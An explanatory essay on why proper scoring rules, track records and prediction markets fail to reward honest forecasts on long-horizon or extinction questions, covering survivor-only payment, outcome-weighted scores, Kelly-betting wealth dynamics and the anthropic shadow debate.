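# Why long-horizon and unresolvable questions break standard forecasting incentives

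## How scoring rules reward honest forecasts, and what they take for granted

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that states how likely a person thinks an event is. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, or a 5% chance of war between two named countries before the end of next year. Weather services have long issued such forecasts, and forecasting tournaments and websites now collect them on politics and other subjects. Tournament organisers need to tell good forecasters from bad ones and to give forecasters a reason to state what they really think. They use scoring rules for both. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a number from the forecast and the actual outcome, which the organiser can treat as points or pay out as money.

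Meteorologists developed these scoring rules for events whose outcomes are soon known, such as tomorrow's rain. Some researchers now want forecasts for the next fifty or hundred years, including whether humanity will survive them. For such forecasts, parts of the argument that the rules reward honest reporting no longer hold.

### Why the obvious formula fails

Suppose an organiser gives a forecaster points equal to the probability she assigned to whatever happened. If she gives snow a 90% chance, she gets 0.9 points if it snows and 0.1 if it stays dry. Zhang and Ding, in the lecture notes *Scoring Rules*, point out that this rule can reward dishonest forecasts. A forecaster who believes that snow has a 60% chance does best by saying 100%. On average, reporting 60% earns her 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, while reporting 100% earns her 0.6.

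Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described weather forecasters who were "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, proposed a penalty built from squared errors. The penalty for each occasion is the sum, over all categories, of the squared difference between the probability given to the category and the outcome (1 if that category occurred, 0 if not). The final score is the average penalty over all occasions. A perfect record scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. His example was a run of ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill at telling one occasion from another would have done best by saying 30% every time,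 for a score of 0.42. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44.

A scoring rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and "strictly proper" if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

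### The Brier payment and what a false report costs

It is convenient to turn Brier's penalty into a reward, in the form that Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, use. Let r be the reported probability. The forecaster receives

1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens,

1 − r² if it does not.

Call this the Brier payment, and read the units as dollars. (Brier's own version counts the error on "rain" and the equal error on "no rain" separately, so its penalties are twice as large. Nothing below depends on that.)

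Now let p be the probability that the forecaster really believes. Her expected payment is each payment times the chance she gives it:

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²].

Multiply out and the expression becomes 1 − p + 2pr − r², which rearranges to

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. The honest report therefore maximizes her expected payoff, and a false one lowers it by exactly (r − p)². The other part, p(1 − p), reflects her uncertainty about the event, and her report doesn't affect it.

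Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 30% chance.

| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment | Cost of not saying 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.19 | $0.99 | $0.75 | $0.04 |
| 30% | $0.51 | $0.91 | $0.79 | $0.00 |
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.04 |

Saying 10% earns her a better score if it stays dry, which she thinks is likely. But weighted by her own probabilities, the loss if it rains is larger than the gain if it stays dry.

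The best-known alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave snow 30% scores about −1.2 when it snows, and someone who gave it 10% scores about −2.3. This rule is also strictly proper. The forecaster in the table expects −0.61 if she says 30%, −0.69 if she says 50% and −0.76 if she says 10%, so here understating the probability lowers her expected score more than overstating it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score.

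The choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. A forecaster who believes 1% and reports 0.1% understates her belief by a factor of ten, yet this costs her only 0.009², or $0.000081, under the Brier payment. That is about 500 times less than the four cents she lost in the table by saying 10% instead of 30%. Under the logarithmic score, the corresponding loss shrinks only about elevenfold, from 0.154 to 0.014, and a forecaster who reports 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which proposes tournaments on threats to the human species, lists the choice of scoring rule among its ten challenges because the distinctions that matter there often lie below 1%.

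### What the proof takes for granted

Look again at the line that multiplies each payment by its probability. It is harmless algebra only if four things are true:

1. Somebody observes the outcome. Otherwise the organiser has nothing to put into the formula.
2. The organiser pays whichever way the question turns out. If one of the two payments never arrives, the expected payment is a different expression with a different maximum.
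3. A dollar is worth as much to the forecaster if the event happens as if it does not.
4. The forecaster is there to receive the money, again in both outcomes.

For tomorrow's rain, all four assumptions are so nearly true that nobody mentions them. The least obvious is the third, that money is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens. A person who will pay a lot for a ticket worth $1 if it rains may think rain likely, or she may sell ice cream and need money more on wet days. Economists call such preferences "state-dependent", and they are hard to rule out from behaviour. As *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes, even a complete list of someone's choices between bets is compatible with every possible belief if her utility may vary with the outcome. Proper scoring rules have the same problem, because the organiser observes only the combined effect of probability and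 the value of money. He can infer the probability only by assuming that money is worth the same to her whether or not it rains.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, use the term "no-stakes condition" for the assumption that nothing else the forecaster cares about depends on the event. They find that this assumption is unnecessary if her utility is linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar is worth the same to her however many she already has. If it is not linear, other stakes can move her best report away from her belief. Armantier and Treich, in *Eliciting Beliefs*, used theory and laboratory experiments to study people with a financial stake in the event they were predicting, and report complex distortions.

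The proof relies on linear utility even when the forecaster has no other stake in the outcome. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* cites Winkler and Murphy's 1970 finding that, under the quadratic rule and the utility functions they examined, risk-averse forecasters shade their reports towards even odds and risk-seeking ones exaggerate. Kadane and his co-authors show that, absent other stakes, this distortion vanishes as the payments approach zero. But shrinking the payments also gives the forecaster less reason to care about them.

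The proof also assumes that the forecaster's reward is her score, but most real tournaments award prizes by rank. Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports more than 90%, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle explained afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

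Attitudes to risk and winner-take-all prizes distort forecasts about next week as easily as forecasts about next century. Organisers can address both problems by giving each forecaster a chance at a prize in proportion to a suitable score, instead of paying money directly. Long horizons weaken incentives through the four numbered conditions.

### A wrong direction or a weak force

A scoring rule can fail in two ways when one of its conditions is broken. Some report other than the forecaster's belief may become the best one, or the honest report may remain best but by too little for the forecaster to care about.

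Waghmare and Ziegel note that multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report. If the Brier payment is cut to a hundredth of its size, the forecaster who says 10% instead of 30% expects to lose 0.04 of a cent instead of four cents, but she still does best by saying 30%. The same is true if she gets an extra $50 whenever it rains, whatever she said, provided her utility is linear.

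A forecaster's best report does change if the payment is multiplied by one factor when the event happens and by another when it does not. Witkowski and colleagues ran into this when they looked for a way to turn scores into chances of winning a single prize. The natural idea was to divide each forecaster's proper score by the sum of everybody's scores. That sum can depend on the outcome, so the division can scale the two payments differently, and forecasters then gain by leaning towards the less likely outcome.

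If a complication, such as a delay, a risk that the organiser goes bankrupt, or a catastrophe, scales both payments by the same factor, the incentive is weaker but still rewards honest forecasts. Otherwise, a forecaster who maximises her expected payment will misreport, and a larger budget makes this worse by increasing what she gains from misreporting.

Weak incentives are the milder problem for honesty, but Gneiting and Raftery write that scoring rules should also encourage careful assessments, and care takes time. Suppose the forecaster now believes 30%, and an afternoon of reading would move her to either 10% or 50%, with equal chances. Without the reading, she expects $0.79. With it, she expects $0.91 if she ends at 10% and $0.75 if she ends at 50%, an average of $0.83, so the reading adds four cents to her expected payment. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, technical conditions aside,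 a rule is strictly proper exactly when the honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of her belief (the curve sags below any straight line drawn between two of its points). For such a function, information that may change the belief always raises the average score.

The reading may not raise her expected payment by enough to justify the time. If the Brier payment is scaled up to $1,000, the afternoon of reading is worth $40. If she values that time at $100, she will skip the reading and report 30%, which is honest but not very informed. The organiser would have to offer more than $2,500 to change her mind. The need for a reward large enough to cover the work is separate from the four conditions above, because the best-report proof takes her belief as given, however she formed it.

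Forecasters may still be honest and diligent when a scoring rule fails. Some people report honestly out of personal integrity, and Karger and colleagues expect effort to depend on both outside rewards and a forecaster's own wish to see existential risks fall. A scoring rule is useful because an organiser does not need to know who has such motives, but when the rule fails, the organiser has to rely on them again.

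### Questions answered late, answered in only some outcomes, or never answered

Some questions can be resolved, but only after a long wait. If the question is whether a country's population will exceed a given figure in 2075, somebody will count, and the organiser or his successor can pay the forecaster or her heirs. The wait makes a dollar of reward worth less to her today, but by the same factor whichever answer turns out to be correct. She therefore still has an incentive to forecast honestly, though it is weaker and can become very weak over decades. For questions about disasters, the discount can depend on the answer. A forecaster asked whether an engineered pandemic will occur within 25 years is more likely to be dead if the answer is yes, so a reward paid in that case is worth less to her today than an equal reward paid if the answer is no.

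A question about human extinction is the extreme case of this problem. If people are still here in 2100, anyone can see that the answer to "Will humanity be extinct by 2100?" is no, and the organiser can pay. If the answer is yes, nobody is left to observe it, pay or collect. The forecaster's expected payment therefore depends only on what she would receive if humanity survives, and she maximises it by reporting a zero probability of extinction, whatever she believes. Because the payment is so distant, the incentive to report zero may be weak, but a bigger reward would only strengthen it.

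Other questions can never be objectively resolved, such as whether a treaty that no government signed would have prevented a war. Karger and colleagues give the example of which of several forecasting questions will turn out to be the most informative to have asked. The organiser has no outcome to enter in the Brier score for such questions, so the payment gives forecasters no incentive to report one probability over another. He can still pay them by scoring their forecasts against a substitute for the outcome, such as what other forecasters said. But a forecaster's best report is then her best guess about that substitute, and whether it matches her belief about the original question depends on which substitute he chose.

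## Why paying only survivors makes zero the best report on extinction

Suppose an organiser asks forecasters for the probability that humanity will be extinct by 2100, and promises to pay them in 2100 by a strictly proper scoring rule. This scheme rewards a report of 0% if four premises hold:

1. If humanity survives, a report of 0% earns more than any other report.
2. If humanity is extinct, the forecaster gets nothing, whatever she reported.
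3. No money changes hands before 2100.
4. The forecaster chooses the report with the highest expected payment.

The first premise follows from the definition of "strictly proper". If a forecaster is certain that humanity will survive, her expected score is the score she gets if it does. Under a strictly proper rule, she maximizes that score only by reporting her true belief, which is a 0% chance of extinction. So if humanity survives, a report of 0% must score higher than any other report.

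Now take a forecaster who believes that extinction has probability p. Write S(r, extinction) and S(r, no extinction) for what a report of r earns in the two cases. If both payments could reach her, she would expect p × S(r, extinction) + (1 − p) × S(r, no extinction). But the payment for extinction never arrives, so she expects only

(1 − p) × S(r, no extinction).

Her belief now appears only in the factor 1 − p. It affects how much she expects to earn, but not which report earns the most. For any belief below 100%, the best report is zero. (If she is certain of extinction, she expects nothing and has no reason to prefer one report to another.)

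The table shows what honesty costs under a Brier payment scaled up to $1,000.

| Belief | Expected payment if she reports it | Expected payment if she reports 0% | Cost of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $989.90 | $990 | $0.10 |
| 10% | $891 | $900 | $9 |
| 50% | $375 | $500 | $125 |

The organiser can't solve this by changing the payment formula. If a forecaster believes extinction has probability p, any payment that only survivors receive has an expected value of 1 − p times an amount that depends on the report. The same report is therefore best whether the forecaster believes p is 1% or 50%, so the organiser can't infer that belief from the report. To learn it, he has to change another part of the setup, for example by paying in advance.

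The forecaster's attitude to risk doesn't matter either. It can distort her report when she would be paid under either outcome, but here she can be paid only if humanity survives. She wants that one payment to be as large as possible, whether she is cautious or reckless.

### The infinite penalty for a wrong zero

The logarithmic score seems to rule out reporting zero, because a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for tournaments on existential risk partly because no later success can make up for that penalty.

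But on this question, the infinite penalty applies only if humanity goes extinct. Nobody is then left to calculate the score, and the forecaster has no money or reputation to lose. If humanity survives, a report of 0% earns the best possible logarithmic score, 0.

The logarithmic score may even make the problem worse for small probabilities. As a forecaster's belief falls from 10% to 1%, the amount they lose by reporting honestly instead of saying zero falls about ninetyfold under the Brier payment, but less than tenfold under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score's sensitivity to small probabilities is normally an advantage, but here it preserves more of the incentive to say zero.

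Forecasting sites often don't accept a forecast of exactly zero. Metaculus limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Its "Baseline score" is a logarithmic score rescaled so that a 50% forecast gets 0 points and a perfect one gets 100. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% gets 99.9 points and one who said 10% gets 85. If it does happen, the first loses 897 points and the second loses 232.

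On an ordinary question, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 10% chance expects about 53 points if she reports 10% and about 0 if she reports 0.1%. If the points count only when the event doesn't happen, she expects about 76 points for reporting 10% and about 90 for reporting 0.1%. Her best report would then be zero, but because the site sets a minimum, it is the lowest number the site allows.

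### What adding a constant does

Adding a fixed amount to every score still leaves zero as the best report. It only affects whether the forecaster wants to take part.

A plain logarithmic score is never positive, so if the organiser turned it into money, forecasters would owe him for taking part. He can persuade them to join by adding a constant to the score or paying a flat fee when they enter. If he instead subtracts so much that even a report of zero loses money, they stay away. None of these changes gives them a reason to report what they believe.

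Metaculus gives 0 points for periods when a forecaster has no active prediction. A forecaster who cares only about points she can collect therefore expects to gain by reporting a 0.1% chance of extinction, even if she has never thought about the question.

### When the reward loses only part of its value

A disaster may make the reward less valuable without making it worthless. Let the payment weight a be how much a dollar of reward counts if the event happens, relative to a dollar if it doesn't. The forecaster then maximises

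p × a × S(r, event) + (1 − p) × S(r, no event).

Dividing by ap + 1 − p doesn't change the best report, because r doesn't appear in that sum. After the division, the two weights add up to 1, and the weight on the event is

q = ap / (ap + 1 − p).

This is the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and whose rewards count equally in both cases. Since the rule is strictly proper, her best report is q. If p is 10% and a is 0.1, she should report 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. If a is 1, she should report her actual belief, p, and if a is 0, she should report zero.

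The formula is simpler in odds, where the odds she reports are a times the odds she believes. In the example, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 90. An organiser who somehow knew that a was 0.1 could multiply her reported odds by ten to recover her belief. If a is 0, he can't recover it, because every belief below 100% leads to the same report.

The logarithmic score's infinite penalty achieves little if the forecaster minds only slightly about being wrong after extinction. If a is one in a million and she believes the chance of extinction is 10%, the penalty keeps her from reporting exactly 0%, but the formula still gives a best report of about one in nine million.

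*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general version of this result and credits it to Gneiting and Ranjan. If an organiser multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by multiplying their probability for each outcome by that outcome's weight and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

Survivor-only payment judges forecasters only when the disaster didn't happen, so it rewards those who never predict one. Lerch and his co-authors were worried about the opposite bias, which favors forecasters who always predict disaster because the public often judges them only after one occurs. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, they compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" forecast that they set 2.5 units too high. Over all the observations, the average squared error was 0.67 for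 the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist one. When they counted only the largest 5% of observations, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

They also discuss weighted scoring rules that emphasise some outcomes and remain proper, but these don't solve the problem for extinction. The censored likelihood score must penalise or pay forecasters for outcomes outside the region of interest, which here means after extinction. The conditional likelihood score can be restricted to worlds where humanity survives, but it then gives the same score to two forecasters who agree about those worlds and disagree completely about how likely extinction is.

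### Catastrophes that leave some people alive

If a catastrophe leaves survivors, someone can establish the answer and perhaps pay the forecasters. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a series of Metaculus questions that define a catastrophe as the human population falling by at least 10% within five years. For "near extinction", the population must also fall by at least 95% within 25 years.

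The payment weight for such questions depends partly on the forecaster's own chance of living through the event. As a rough guide, suppose that she faces the same risk as everyone else, that she would otherwise certainly live to collect, that money keeps its value and that she doesn't care what her heirs receive. If she believes the event has a 10% chance, her best reports are:

| Share of humanity killed | Payment weight a | Best report |
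|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

The distortion is small for the mildest catastrophe here and severe for near extinction, so a forecaster who thinks the two equally likely would report the milder one as more than sixteen times as probable.

The assumption that money keeps its value is optimistic. An Australian commenting on the LessWrong post *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* hesitates to bet on nuclear war because most markets pay in US dollars. He expects his own government to function better after such a war than nearly any other, but a promise of US dollars may be worth little by then. For him, *a* could be well below 1 even if he is sure to survive.

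### Why other long-range questions are affected too

The same problem affects questions that don't mention extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it arrives, a 30% chance of ending humanity before the organiser pays. For simplicity, assume humanity is safe if the technology doesn't arrive.

| What happens | Probability | What a report of r earns |
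|---|---|---|
| The technology arrives and humanity survives | 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 | S(r, arrives) |
| The technology arrives and ends humanity | 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18 | Nothing |
| The technology doesn't arrive | 0.40 | S(r, doesn't arrive) |

She is paid only in the first and last rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.82. Her best report is therefore 0.42 / 0.82, or about 51%. This is her honest probability that the technology arrives given that humanity survives, but she was asked a different question. The weight formula gives the same result with a = 0.7.

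The error grows with the danger. If she thought the technology had only a 5% chance of ending humanity, she would report 59%, close to her actual belief that it has a 60% chance of arriving. If she thought it had a 90% chance of ending humanity, she would report 13%, though her belief about its arrival hadn't changed. A reader who took the 13% at face value would conclude that the technology was unlikely to arrive, when the forecaster thinks it probably will and that it would probably end humanity if it did.

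Forecasters do best by overstating the probability of events that make extinction less likely. In general, *a* is the chance that humanity survives until payment if the event happens, divided by that chance if it doesn't. If the event doesn't affect the chance of survival, *a* is 1 and forecasters do best by reporting honestly, even if the overall risk of extinction is high.

*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* also finds that if extinction cancels a bet, the bettor's break-even price is the event's probability given no extinction. Its author gave a rough example using a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which he thought would delay dangerous AI. He supposed that humanity had a 3% chance of extinction during 2025, and a 0.2% chance if the invasion happened. That raised the value of a 9-cent contract on the invasion to only 9.27 cents. Over a single year, the distortion can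 easily be smaller than the forecaster's uncertainty about the event itself.

The distortion also depends on whether extinction comes before payment. The post imagines a market on whether a president will press a button that launches every nuclear weapon three weeks later. The market would settle before the launch, so a bettor who counted on extinction to cancel her losses would have to pay them. Similarly, in the 2040 example, a technology that arrives in 2039 and ends humanity in 2060 doesn't distort a forecast that the organiser pays for in 2041, as long as the forecaster values the money when she receives it.

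This applies to real bets. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox describes one he made with the economist Robin Hanson about which kind of artificial general intelligence will first control more computing power than humans do. Hanson wins if it is based on emulations (computer copies of human brains); otherwise, Fox wins. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in stock funds at the time of the bet is worth by then.

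Suppose someone considering this bet thinks emulations and other systems are equally likely to come first, but that emulations would have a 10% chance of killing everyone before the loser pays and other systems a 40% chance. The chance that emulations come first and someone is left to pay is then 0.45, against 0.30 for other systems. She should bet as if Hanson's side had a 60% chance of winning, although she believes emulations have a 50% chance of coming first.

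Some questions have an answer only if everyone is dead. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* asks when the last human will die. If humanity survives, there is no date to score, and if it goes extinct, nobody is left to score the forecasts. Every date therefore earns the same, so the score gives forecasters no reason to prefer one answer over another or to think about the question at all.

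### Forecasters who care about more than the reward

The proof so far has assumed a forecaster who wants only her payment, but real forecasters have noticed the incentive too. About 1,800 people have made forecasts on the Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). In a comment he called "pseudo humorous", one of them wrote that the best strategy was to "assign the lowest possible probability", since nobody would care about the result if humanity were gone.

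In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one participant suspected that some forecasters took such advice seriously. Another replied that the strategy made little sense even for someone who liked points, because the reward was so remote. In a rough calculation from the same discussion, Metaculus had a 6% chance of existing in 2100, the user had a 1% chance of being alive, and, if both happened, there was a 15% chance that the user would still care. The chance of enjoying the reward was therefore about one in 10,000, so a slight wish to be accurate could easily outweigh the reward.

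Both sides are right about part of this. The remoteness of the reward shrinks the incentive to say zero, but doesn't turn it into an incentive to be honest. What she reports depends on how strong her other motives are. Suppose that misreporting makes her uncomfortable today, by an amount worth k × (r − p)² dollars to her, and that the survivor-only Brier payment is scaled up to M dollars at today's value. Her best report is then

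p / (1 + (1 − p) × M / k).

If she believes the probability of extinction is 10% and the prize M equals k, she reports about 5.3%. If the prize is ten times larger, she reports 1%. If it is one ten-thousandth of k, she reports almost exactly 10%. In this model, an organiser who can't pay anyone after extinction gets the most honest forecasts by offering no reward for the score.

Honour and social norms can therefore motivate accurate forecasts of extinction where the scoring rule can't, because a forecaster feels their influence while she is alive. The participant who dismissed the distant reward thought the argument might have some force for shorter-horizon questions, and suggested that people should treat chasing points at the expense of accuracy as a form of defection. Reputation is less reliable because it depends on what others admire, and a forecaster may care more about looking level-headed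 than being accurate.

A forecaster who has spent years reporting her real beliefs on ordinary questions may keep doing so on extinction questions. But habit could also distort her answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asks whether experience in markets and tournaments biases skilled forecasters downwards on extinction. The post concerns the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest whose organisers attached most of the prize money to tasks other than the extinction questions. A few participants reported exactly zero on those questions, but we can't infer their motives from that alone, because they may have thought the risk negligible.

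When payment gives forecasters no incentive to be honest, their forecasts resemble answers to an opinion survey. People who bet on extinction on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, can't collect if they are right, and the LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck finds in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that the prices behave more like opinion polls. Forecasters may still answer carefully and sincerely, but for reasons other than the reward.

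## Why track records and accumulated winnings favour optimists

A forecaster who can't collect money after human extinction might still care about her reputation. She could publish probabilities of extinction for decades and let people judge her record as they would a weather forecaster's. But anyone who reads that record lives in a world where humanity survived, so the forecaster who gave extinction the lower probability has the better score.

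Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct each decade. At the start of each decade, a pessimist correctly puts the chance at 10%, and an optimist puts it at 0.1%. Their logarithmic scores are as follows.

| What happens in the decade | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | −0.001 | −0.105 | Optimist gains 0.104 |
| Humanity goes extinct | −6.908 | −2.303 | Pessimist gains 4.605 |

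Humanity survives all ten decades with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the optimist then finishes 1.04 points ahead. In the other 65% of cases, extinction wipes out her lead and the pessimist finishes between 3.7 and 4.6 points ahead. Averaged over all cases, the pessimist leads by about 2.4 points. But survivors see only their own century, in which the optimist won.

Another strictly proper scoring rule would change the size of the optimist's lead but not who has it, because all such rules give a lower probability a better score when the event doesn't happen. Waiting longer doesn't help either, because only extinction would correct the ranking, and then nobody would be left to read the record. Waiting would work if the forecasts were about a flood with a 10% chance per decade, because the optimist loses more points in one flood than she gains in 44 dry decades.

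Finance has a milder version of this problem. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It loses $10.20 on average, yet it is slightly more likely than not to make money 34 times in a row. He also retells Nassim Taleb's story of a trader who made close to $80 million in six years without a bad quarter, then lost $300 million in a single catastrophe. The trader's investors could at least see the loss and revise their opinion of him.

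Pessimists' track records also look worse when people act on their warnings. If the precautions work, the disaster doesn't happen and the warning seems exaggerated. Yudkowsky quotes Taleb's remark that prevention is "generally a silent and thankless activity".

### How betting turns the lead into wealth

If the two forecasters bet against each other, the optimist's lead becomes a lead in money. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse traders who stake the fraction of their wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth after the bet. They prove that the market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Once the outcome is known, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the probability she gave that outcome, divided by the market's probability for it.

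An optimist who puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at 0.1% and a pessimist who puts it at 10% each start with $50. They trade a contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct within the decade, and we assume for now that both treat the $1 as money they could spend. The price starts at 5.05 cents, halfway between their beliefs. The pessimist buys about $2.61 worth of contracts, and the optimist keeps that money if humanity survives. Each safe decade multiplies the optimist's wealth relative to the pessimist's by 0.999 / 0.9, the ratio of the survival probabilities they assigned, so after ten safe decades the optimist has about 2.8 times as much money as the pessimist.

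| Decades survived | Chance of surviving that long | Optimist's share of the money | Market's probability for the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5.05% |
| 1 | 90% | 52.6% | 4.79% |
| 5 | 59% | 62.8% | 3.79% |
| 10 | 35% | 74.0% | 2.68% |
| 20 | 12% | 89.0% | 1.19% |

The price falls only because the trader who is wrong now has more of the money. Neither trader has changed their mind, and the true risk is still 10%.

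Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that the market's total logarithmic loss can't exceed the best trader's by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that trader's initial share of the money. This guarantee is useful for ordinary questions, but in a world that has survived, the "best" trader on extinction is whoever gave it the lowest probability, so the market is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its most extreme optimist. They also simulated a market with 100 traders whose beliefs ranged from 0% to 100%, and the price closely followed how often the event had occurred, which for extinction is always zero in survivors' observations.

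Economists have a more general argument that markets should reward accurate beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome, traders who learn correctly from evidence come out ahead in the long run, other things being equal, but that this can fail in incomplete markets. No market is complete in this sense when extinction is a possible outcome, because a contract that pays out after extinction is worth nothing to its owner.

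The post *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* applies this worry to futarchy, Robin Hanson's proposal to let betting markets guide government policy. It argues that people who overestimate the risk of a catastrophe gradually lose their money if they bet on it, while people who underestimate the risk lose nothing until the catastrophe happens, and even then they lose money only if somebody honours the bets. It presents this as a larger problem than the death of bettors, since some catastrophes would leave survivors or take a long time to kill everyone.

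The post calls both errors irrational, but betting as if the risk were lower than it is can be profitable even for someone who knows better, for the same reason that zero is the best report when only survivors are paid. Pessimists who keep buying contracts lose their money. A pessimist who realises that he could never spend his winnings will stop buying and keep his money, but then nobody is left to hold the price above the optimist's 0.1%.

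### How much of the lead is earned

The optimist can reply that she said the world wouldn't end, and it didn't. People often make this argument about predictions of doom in general. Levy (2024) observes in *Dreaming of the End of the World* that such predictions "have always failed to materialise". *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds to a version of the argument by Ryan Briggs, who pointed to the many people who had wrongly expected the world to end or gods to overturn it.

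The optimist is partly right. A safe century has a 99% chance if her forecasts are correct and a 35% chance if the pessimist's are. The first figure is 2.8 times the second, so by Bayes' rule a judge who sees a safe century should multiply the odds in her favour by 2.8. Her wealth relative to the pessimist's grew by the same factor. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that if a trader's initial share of the money is the prior probability that she is right, her share after the bets is the posterior probability. A judge who began with equal trust in the two forecasters should end up 74% confident in the optimist. In this example he would be wrong, even though he reasoned correctly from the evidence he had.

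A factor of 2.8 is modest for a hundred years of evidence, though. A judge who began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the pessimist should still be 76% confident in him. A judge who only counts wins would see the optimist ahead in all ten decades and could easily think the evidence for the optimist is much stronger than it is. The record is also almost no help in choosing between optimists. Someone who gave extinction one chance in a million per decade beats someone who said 0.1%, but a safe century is only 1.01 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second.

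Levy mentions religious groups that wrongly predicted the end of the world on a specific date. They should be judged more harshly than the pessimist because they made bolder claims. One uneventful day refutes someone who was certain of the date, while someone who gives extinction a 10% chance per decade expects most decades to pass safely.

The blogger Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone who estimated in 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis, that the chance of nuclear war was 1% each year. After 62 years without one, she should have lowered her estimate to about 0.64% if she had been very unsure of it, but only to 0.99% if she had been confident that the risk was close to 1%. Dynomight favours the less confident starting point, since nobody understands the causes of nuclear war well enough to be sure of the figure, but still thinks that 62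 years justify only a small adjustment.

Forecasters have an incentive to understate the risk even when the judge makes exactly the right adjustment. The judge exists only in worlds that survived, and in all of them he should raise his opinion of the optimist. A forecaster who wants his good opinion therefore gains by reporting a lower risk than she believes.

### What survivors may infer about the risk

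Philosophers dispute a related question: whether the fact that only survivors can examine the past distorts what they learn from it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share that had a catastrophe is

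PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is 1/11, or about 9%. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability is 5.5 times the estimate people would make from their own history. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they say people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but denies that survivors should adjust their estimates upwards. Suppose history shows an eruption in one period out of eleven, on average. A true rate of 50% could produce this history if Earth had been very lucky. But at that rate, and with Q at 10%, the chance of surviving even ten periods is about 0.25%. If the true rate is 1/11, the chance is about 43%. Survivors should therefore think the true rate is close to the one they observe. In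 Thomas's terms, life's survival suggests that eruptions are rare, the observed frequency then suggests that they are more common than that, and the two effects cancel out.

Thomas argues that whether an observer could have died shouldn't affect their estimate of the risk. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, a Martian who faces no risk from eruptions there. Only Jill could have seen Earth destroyed, but if it survives, they know the same facts about its history, so Thomas thinks they should estimate the same risk. He contrasts this with a researcher who seeks out centenarians and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This tells the researcher little about their diet, because he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead picked people when they were young and they had all reached 100, he would have good evidence that the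 diet was healthy.

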